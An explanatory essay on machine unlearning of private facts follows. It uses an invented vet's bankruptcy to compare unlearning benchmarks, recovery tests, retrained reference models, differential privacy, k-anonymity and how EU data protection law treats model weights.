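Longer questions likely get past unlearning in part because the model never has to state the erased fact. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods and found that models tend to keep the erased facts in their middle layers, as they often do after editing. If those layers still produce the year of Varga's bankruptcy, later layers may use it to identify the prime minister, even though the model no longer gives the year when asked.

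A method can also pass these tests by forgetting too much. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with questions that have the same answer as the erased fact. A model that has unlearned Tom Cruise's citizenship should fail to name the continent of his country, but it should still know that Andy Warhol was American. For Varga, the questions would be about other people who went bankrupt in 2009. A method that only made the model less likely to say "2009" would fail this check.

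Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, compare direct questions with reversed ones and with questions that take two or three steps. They also propose a method, NEDS, that combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten closely related facts, so that the model keeps those. They measure the overlap between a model's replies and the right answers. The models had not known all the answers to begin with, so the table gives the overlap after unlearning as a share of the overlap before:

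| Model and method | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Questions with two or three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 39% | 88% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 2% | 107% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 1% | 42% | under 1% |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 0% | 69% | under 1% |

After gradient ascent, Mistral would pass any unlearning test that asked only direct questions, but it kept half of its performance on longer questions and all of it on reversed ones. NEDS nearly eliminated correct answers to longer questions in both Llama and Mistral. Overlap on the facts to be kept stayed about the same in Llama and rose in Mistral. Reversed questions remained the weak point, as in several of the tests on people.

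GONE avoids the conflict in Varga's case by design, because the facts it expects a model to keep can't lead anyone to the erased fact within three steps. The clinic's bankruptcy would not qualify, so the benchmark can't show what happens when a fact that others need is also a clue to the erased one. NEDS might even train the model to keep that clue, since it protects facts closely related to the target, while DUMIC would delete it.

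### Six ways to reach the same fact

Most of these longer questions are simple chains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added five other forms of reasoning. The table adapts each form to Varga and gives the results for NPO on three models. A result of 100 means the model lost all of its original accuracy on that type of question, and 0 means it lost none.

| Form | A question about Varga | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
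|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | When did she go bankrupt? | 72 | 28 | 59 |
| Chain | Who was prime minister that year? | 61 | 25 | 66 |
| General rule | Anyone who went bankrupt in 2009 was barred from office until 2014. Until when was she barred? | 63 | 28 | 55 |
| Rule in reverse | Nobody on the 2010 council had ever gone bankrupt. Was she on it? | 27 | 52 | 42 |
| Another name | When did she go bankrupt? (using her former surname) | 60 | 24 | 50 |
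| Common feature | What happened to both her and Jonas in 2009? | 44 | 33 | 66 |
| Elimination | Two of the clinic's three owners stayed solvent. Who is the third? | 31 | 5 | 16 |

Chains were about as easy to block as direct questions, but elimination was much harder. NPO removed only 5% of Qwen3-14B's accuracy on elimination questions and 16% of Qwen3-32B's. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would therefore overestimate how well the unlearning had worked.

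The pattern depends on the method. PALU, which changes the model's predictions mainly for the first few words of an answer, worked well on elimination questions in Llama (79) but made the model better at applying general rules (−26). A developer therefore can't test one difficult form of question and assume the result holds for the others.

Some of these differences may reflect how easy the questions are to guess rather than what the model remembers. An elimination question rules out wrong answers, and a question that reverses a rule may have only two possible answers. Qian and colleagues have no retrained reference model, so they can't tell how many of the correct answers are guesses.

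Their recovery tests are better evidence that facts survived. One test stores each weight with less precision, a common way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. In Llama, this alone brought back 82% of the answers that NPO had removed, for both direct and longer questions. NPO changes the weights so little that rounding can undo the changes. A developer might make a model unlearn Varga's bankruptcy, then accidentally restore the fact by compressing the model for release.

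### What a search for paths can miss

A cut protects Varga only if the search has found every path. In Gemma, DUMIC kept 1,376 supporting paths, while a search of the graph the researchers built from the novels found 2,794. The gap was smaller in Qwen (2,618 and 3,197). When the researchers increased the number of targets from 100 to 200, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.92 to 0.73. They suggest that the search may have found fewer of the paths for the additional targets.

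The search also starts from the subject of the target fact, which for Varga means her name. It would miss anything the model learned about "the vet by the station" without connecting that vet to Ilse Varga, unless the developer also searched from descriptions of her.

A user can deduce an erased fact by elimination. If the model retains the names of the clinic's three owners and the fact that two of them stayed solvent, a user who has heard that one owner went bankrupt can work out that it was Varga. The clues are facts about the other two owners, and the graph has no path from Varga to 2009 that the developer could cut.

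The direct associations that Maharjan and Liu suspect in their results for obscure people would be even harder to remove. DUMIC looks for facts that the model can state and confirm, so it would probably miss a vague tendency to connect a vet in that town with financial trouble.

Even after a search has found the right facts to erase, unlearning may not be able to separate them from the facts the model should keep. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning one piece of knowledge from a longer passage of text is hard. If the model learned about the clinic, its owners and their bankruptcy from a single article, the developer may not be able to remove the bankruptcy and keep the rest.

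Much of this evidence comes from fiction. DUMIC's 4,122 relationships among 1,862 people and things come from novels, and many appear often on the web. The researchers also chose the facts with the most supporting paths, which are useful for testing whether cutting paths works but unlike what a model knows about Varga. If only two or three paths led to her bankruptcy, there would be less to cut, but the model would also be less sure of each fact, and DUMIC might discard a weak clue that a determined user could still exploit.

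Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that NEDS may work less well for isolated private facts, because it relies on related facts to limit the damage. They argue that even little-known people usually have enough connections, such as an employer and a home. That is probably true of Varga, but her clinic and town are connected to many other people too.

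## What would count as having forgotten the person

A developer who has unlearned, edited or cut away Ilse Varga's bankruptcy still has to tell her whether the model has forgotten it. The answer depends on which standard the developer applies. The four in this table differ most in what they require when a user describes her without naming her.

| Standard | What it requires when a user describes Varga without naming her |
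|---|---|
| The model doesn't reveal the bankruptcy in response to her name | Nothing |
| Nobody can recover the bankruptcy from the model's weights | The description brings back no memory of the bankruptcy, even after fine-tuning or a search of the model's internal vectors |
| The model behaves like the retrained reference | The model answers as it would if it had never read about her |
| Nobody can use the model to single her out | The model can't work out whom the description fits, even if the user supplies the documents |

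These standards are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest. A model could match the reference's answers while the bankruptcy remained in its weights, so it would meet the third standard but fail the second. A model damaged by unlearning might retain no trace of the bankruptcy and still behave quite differently from the reference.

European law already applies something like the first standard to search engines, even though that standard may look too weak to be useful. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), discusses a 2019 ruling on Google by the EU's Court of Justice. The court required Google to hide certain results from people in the EU who search for a person's name, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. A search for the town, "vet" and "bankruptcy" could presumably still find the same page.

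### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish two goals in unlearning research. Removal takes the influence of training data out of a model's weights, while suppression keeps information out of its answers. The group counts only retraining without the data, or a method with an equivalent guarantee, as full removal. Most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression by this definition, and the group considers them closer to training a model to behave well than to making it forget.

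Suppressed information can stay in the weights and come back, as it did in the relearning tests. Removing information doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce it. A model that has never seen a particular phone number may still produce it, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also give the example of an image generator trained only on freely licensed pictures. It could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's own photos of the character.

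Suppression can also require the developer to keep the information. A filter that blocks answers about Varga's bankruptcy has to recognize them. To work when she is described rather than named, it has to store the facts that "the vet in that town who was born in 1971" is Varga and that she went bankrupt, which is what she wanted the developer to erase.

### Comparing the model with one that never read about her

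Suppose that researchers ask several models whether the vet in that town who was born in 1971 ever went bankrupt, and record the probability of "yes". These numbers are invented:

| Source of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 |
| Model after unlearning | 0.41 |
| Retrained reference | 0.08 |
| Share of all vets who have gone bankrupt (the base rate) | 0.03 |

The reference has never read about Varga, so it can only infer an answer from other data. Whatever the unlearned model adds to that must come from her documents:

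surviving memory = 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33

inference from other data = 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05

By the same calculation, the original model had 0.64 of memory (0.72 − 0.08), so unlearning removed a little less than half of it. Without the reference, researchers could only compare 0.41 with the base rate, and would wrongly count the 0.05 as memory too. That 0.05 didn't come from Varga's data, so unlearning her data shouldn't remove it. It might come from reports that many clinics in the region closed in 2009.

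The target for unlearning is therefore 0.08, not zero. A probability far below the one for similar vets could arouse suspicion, just as a refusal can.

Researchers would need several reference models for this comparison because training involves chance. Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can give significantly different outputs. If five reference models gave results between 0.05 and 0.12, a result of 0.41 would be strong evidence of memory, but 0.10 would not. Researchers would also need to ask about other vets, because a method that damages the model could lower the result to 0.08 without removing anything specific to Varga.

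### Which documents are hers

The reference is only as good as the decision about which documents to leave out. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with photos. If someone asks a developer to delete pictures of them, the developer could delete only those that show nobody else, or also family photos, or also photos where the person is in the background. Text about Varga raises the same difficulty, and the choice can change the measured result. Here are three possible references for the same unlearned model, again with invented numbers:

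| Documents left out of the reference's training data | Probability in the reference | Surviving memory, if the unlearned model gives 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that name Varga | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Those that name or describe her | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus everything about the clinic's bankruptcy | 0.04 | 0.37 |

If a developer removed only the documents that name her from the reference model's training data, that model would still learn about the bankruptcy from reports that don't name her. The unlearned model would then look better than it is by comparison, and the developer would report that it retained little information about her.

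The second row seems to me the fairest choice for Varga, because a report about "the vet by the station" is about her even though it doesn't name her. The third row would also delete a record that other people may need. But the line between the second and third rows isn't sharp. For example, an article about the clinic might mention "one of its owners, a local vet" in a single sentence.

Finding the documents that describe Varga without giving a name is also hard. The developer would have to search billions of pages for them, probably with the help of a language model. That model would need to be good at identifying people from a few attributes, and it would still miss some of the documents.

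Removal also takes more computation when a person's documents are scattered. To avoid retraining a whole model, a developer can split the training data into parts, called shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. After a removal request, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained the data. This works well if all of a person's data is in one shard. Varga's documents come from a court, a newspaper and a professional register, so they could easily be in three.

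### Clues that a user brings back

Even a perfect reference can produce the erased fact if the user supplies enough information. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe how this works for concepts. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn what a tiger is. The model still knows what cats are, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognize other animals, such as zebras. A user can then define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and X̂ is what the developer wanted to erase:

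M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

The unlearned model behaves like the original when given the right prompt. A model that had never learned about tigers would do the same, so better unlearning can't prevent it.

Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to dangerous or otherwise forbidden knowledge and explicitly exclude privacy. Bogen and colleagues extend the argument to people. In their example, a developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about the person's health.

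The extension is reasonable, but while anyone can define a tiger without the model's help, a user who could state Varga's bankruptcy in the prompt would already know about it. The danger comes from clues that don't state the bankruptcy outright. If a user wrote that the vet's clinic closed in 2009, that she sold her house that year and that she has worked as an employee ever since, a capable model could infer that she probably went bankrupt.

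Clues can also keep researchers from detecting what the unlearned model still remembers. Suppose that with these three clues the reference gives a probability of 0.80 and the unlearned model gives 0.85. The gap is 0.05, compared with 0.33 for the bare description, even though the unlearned model retains just as much about Varga. To detect memory, researchers should ask questions that identify her but reveal as little else as possible.

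Whether such inferences are a problem depends on what the person objects to. If Varga objects only to a company training on her data without permission, an inference from other people's data may not matter, as Bogen and colleagues observe. California's privacy regulators, however, treat an inference about a consumer as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of that consumer.

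### What no useful dataset can rule out

The fourth standard is that nobody can use the model to single Varga out. It is related to Tore Dalenius's 1977 proposal in statistics that a published dataset should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful dataset can guarantee this.

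In Dwork's example, someone knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A dataset that reveals the average height then reveals hers, even if she isn't in it. Similarly, if a neighbour has heard that Varga earns 5,000 less than the average vet in her county, and a survey puts the average at 60,000, the neighbour learns that she earns 55,000. If Varga refused to take part in the survey, the average would hardly change, because the county has 200 vets.

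The general proof doesn't depend on such coincidences. A dataset is useful only if people can learn something new from it. Someone could encrypt a secret about Varga using that new information as the password. The encrypted secret is useless by itself, and the dataset may contain nothing about her, but anyone who has both can read the secret.

Dwork proposed a promise that a dataset's owner can keep. Differential privacy limits how much difference one person's data can make. A randomized procedure κ satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

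Pr(κ(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(κ(D₂) ∈ S)

The number ε sets the strength of the promise, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The procedure could be the whole process of training a model and asking it a question. Suppose that this process would produce "yes, that vet went bankrupt" with a probability of 0.08 without any of Varga's documents. Differential privacy then limits the probability with them:

| ε for all of Varga's documents together | e^ε | Highest probability of "yes" with her documents |
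|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.99 |

The last row shows why the definition of a record matters. If a developer promises an ε of 1 for each document and five documents are about Varga, the five together get an ε of 5, which barely protects her. A promise per person would be much stronger, but the developer would again have to know which documents are about her.

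Differential privacy limits only what her own data adds. Like the retrained reference, it permits inferences from other people's data, so it doesn't reduce the 0.08. Some people argue that a model trained this way never needs to unlearn anyone, which I find convincing for a small enough ε. But the protection requires adding randomness during training, which tends to make models less accurate.

### Hiding a person's record among k others

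Another approach tries to make a person's data anonymous instead of removing its influence. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, argue that this is enough to satisfy the law, because anonymized data is no longer personal. Their method, EUPG, prepares for requests before anyone makes one:

1. Sort the training records into groups of at least k similar people, and shuffle the identifying attributes within each group.
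2. Train a base model on the shuffled records.
3. Fine-tune it on the original records, and release the resulting model.
4. When someone asks to be forgotten, delete the released model, return to the base model and fine-tune it on everyone else's original records.

The new model has learned from the person's record only in its shuffled form. This is how the first step might work for Varga in a group of three:

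| Identifying attributes | Bankruptcy in the original records | Bankruptcy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Vet, born in 1971, Varga's town | 2009 | Never |
| Vet, born in 1968, next town | Never | 2009 |
| Vet, born in 1973, next town | Never | Never |

Someone who sees the shuffled records can tell that one of these vets went bankrupt in 2009, but has only a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. This is a probabilistic version of k-anonymity, in which the chance of linking a person to their record is at most 1/k, even for someone who knows how the method works. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues mostly used k = 30, which gives a maximum of 3.3%. European and Canadian medicines regulators recommend a limit of 9% for clinical data.

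The experiments on EUPG covered three tables of personal data, on income, heart disease and credit, and one collection of small images. After the models had forgotten 5% of the records, membership inference attacks on those trained on the tables did little better than guessing. Neural networks trained on the tables stayed about as accurate as retrained ones, though each request took five passes through the retained data, compared with 50 to train a model from scratch.

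In the table above, shuffling moves Varga's bankruptcy to a vet who has never been bankrupt. This side effect would matter more for a language model than for a model that predicts heart disease. Fine-tuning on the vet's real record should correct the error, but if the vet later asks to be forgotten too, the correction will disappear.

The proof of the 1/k limit also assumes what Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call "no known dependencies between forgotten and retained data". The developer must delete all of the person's data, and an attacker must not know of any connection between the deleted data and the rest. This may be roughly true for a table with one row per person, since one customer's credit record usually reveals little about another customer.

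The assumption fails for biographies because people's lives overlap. In the fourth step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the original documents about Varga's husband, Jonas, including the statement that "Jonas and his wife" went bankrupt in 2009. A neighbour who knows about the marriage can then learn about her bankruptcy from the model with near certainty, whether k is 30 or 3,000.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues write that all the literature on unlearning makes this assumption, often without stating it. A retrained reference model is still correct if it was trained on text about Jonas, because it only has to show what a model would do without Varga's documents. But the 1/k limit is meant to bound what an attacker can find out, and it fails as soon as the attacker knows about the marriage.

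Ordinary text also poses a practical obstacle because it has no columns to shuffle. A developer would first have to find the identifying details in every document, which could include a prize at a dog show. No one has yet tried EUPG on language models.

### Descriptions under European law

Varga's right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a company to erase someone's personal data in certain situations, such as when the company used the data unlawfully, no longer needs it, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after the person objects. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article doesn't specify how a model should behave after the data is erased, and Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute how it applies to trained models.

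The law is clearer about descriptions. Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including someone who can be identified indirectly. Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions singling a person out as one way to identify them. Under this recital, companies should consider every means of identification that they or anyone else would be reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

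By this test, the newspaper report on "the vet by the station" is almost certainly Varga's personal data, because a reader with a public register of vets could identify her in minutes. A developer who searches only for her name would miss data that the law protects.

In September 2025, the Court of Justice made the test depend more on who holds the data. *EDPS v SRB* concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the board could match to people. The court held that such pseudonymized data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), its status depends on whether the recipient could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be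 used. Wery (2025), in *Pseudonymisation*, likewise concludes that data can stop being personal for the recipient.

I doubt that an AI developer in Varga's case could successfully argue that it is in Deloitte's position because it holds a report about an unnamed vet and doesn't know who she is. Deloitte had no access to the board's codes, while anyone can consult a public register. The developer also owns a tool that is good at matching descriptions to names, as the experiments with forum accounts showed. The argument would be stronger for someone whose attributes appear in no public source.

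The European Commission wanted to write this approach into Article 4(1). Under its November 2025 proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, information would not be personal for an organization that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, according to the text published by the National Law Review. The EU's data protection authorities objected. They recommended that the law define what personal data is rather than what it isn't, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

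On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their own position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymized data, as Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, instead describes the new text as a "relative" definition. Both descriptions may be fair. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September draft that would keep the general definition but not treat pseudonymized data as personal for an organization that couldn't identify the individual.

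None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, probably in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The member states' text would also confirm that companies can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Varga would then have no consent to withdraw, and would have to object to the training or show that it was unlawful.

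### Whether the weights contain personal data

If a model's weights contain no personal data, a developer has nothing in them to erase and only has to control the model's answers. Hamburg's data protection authority took this position in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and the numerical relationships between them, not records of people. On this view, keeping a model is not in itself a use of personal data, although the model's answers can be.

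The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in its *Opinion 28/2024*. It concluded that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer has to show that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model, or obtain it by asking the model questions. As with Recital 26, the assessment covers all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Those surely include a question that describes Varga without naming her, since asking it costs nothing and takes seconds.

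The technical evidence favours the board. GPT-J could reproduce real email addresses, and the relearning tests showed that facts can stay in the weights after unlearning. It makes little difference that the weights are only numbers, since a compressed file can also hold names in unreadable form.

Hamburg's view is more plausible for a person whose data barely affects the model's answers. In the invented example, the unlearned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.41, so it would still answer "no" more often than "yes", and a user would learn very little from one answer. But the user could ask the same question about all 20 vets in the town, and if the model gave around 0.08 for the others, Varga would stand out. The other vets' probabilities would be a rough substitute for the retrained reference. I would count even this small effect as information about her, although a court might not.

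The European Data Protection Board has since opened its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to public comment. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a developer can at least be precise about what it claims to have achieved.

### Matching the claim to the test

| What the developer claims | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't reveal the bankruptcy in response to Varga's name | Questions that use her name, in many wordings and languages |
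| It doesn't reveal the bankruptcy in response to a description | Questions with different combinations of her attributes, with and without written reasoning, and the same questions about other vets |
| The bankruptcy is no longer in the weights | Relearning tests, searches of the internal vectors and compression of the weights, with the same tests on a retrained reference |
| The model behaves as if it had never read about her | A comparison with several references, trained without the documents that name or describe her |
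| Nobody can deduce the bankruptcy from what the model still holds | A search for supporting facts that also starts from descriptions, and questions that combine those facts with what her neighbours know |
| Nobody can link her to her record with a probability above 1/k | A proof, and evidence that the retained documents reveal nothing about her |
| Her data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε | A proof that covers all her documents together |
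| Nobody can use the model to single her out | No test could support this for a model that can read and compare documents |
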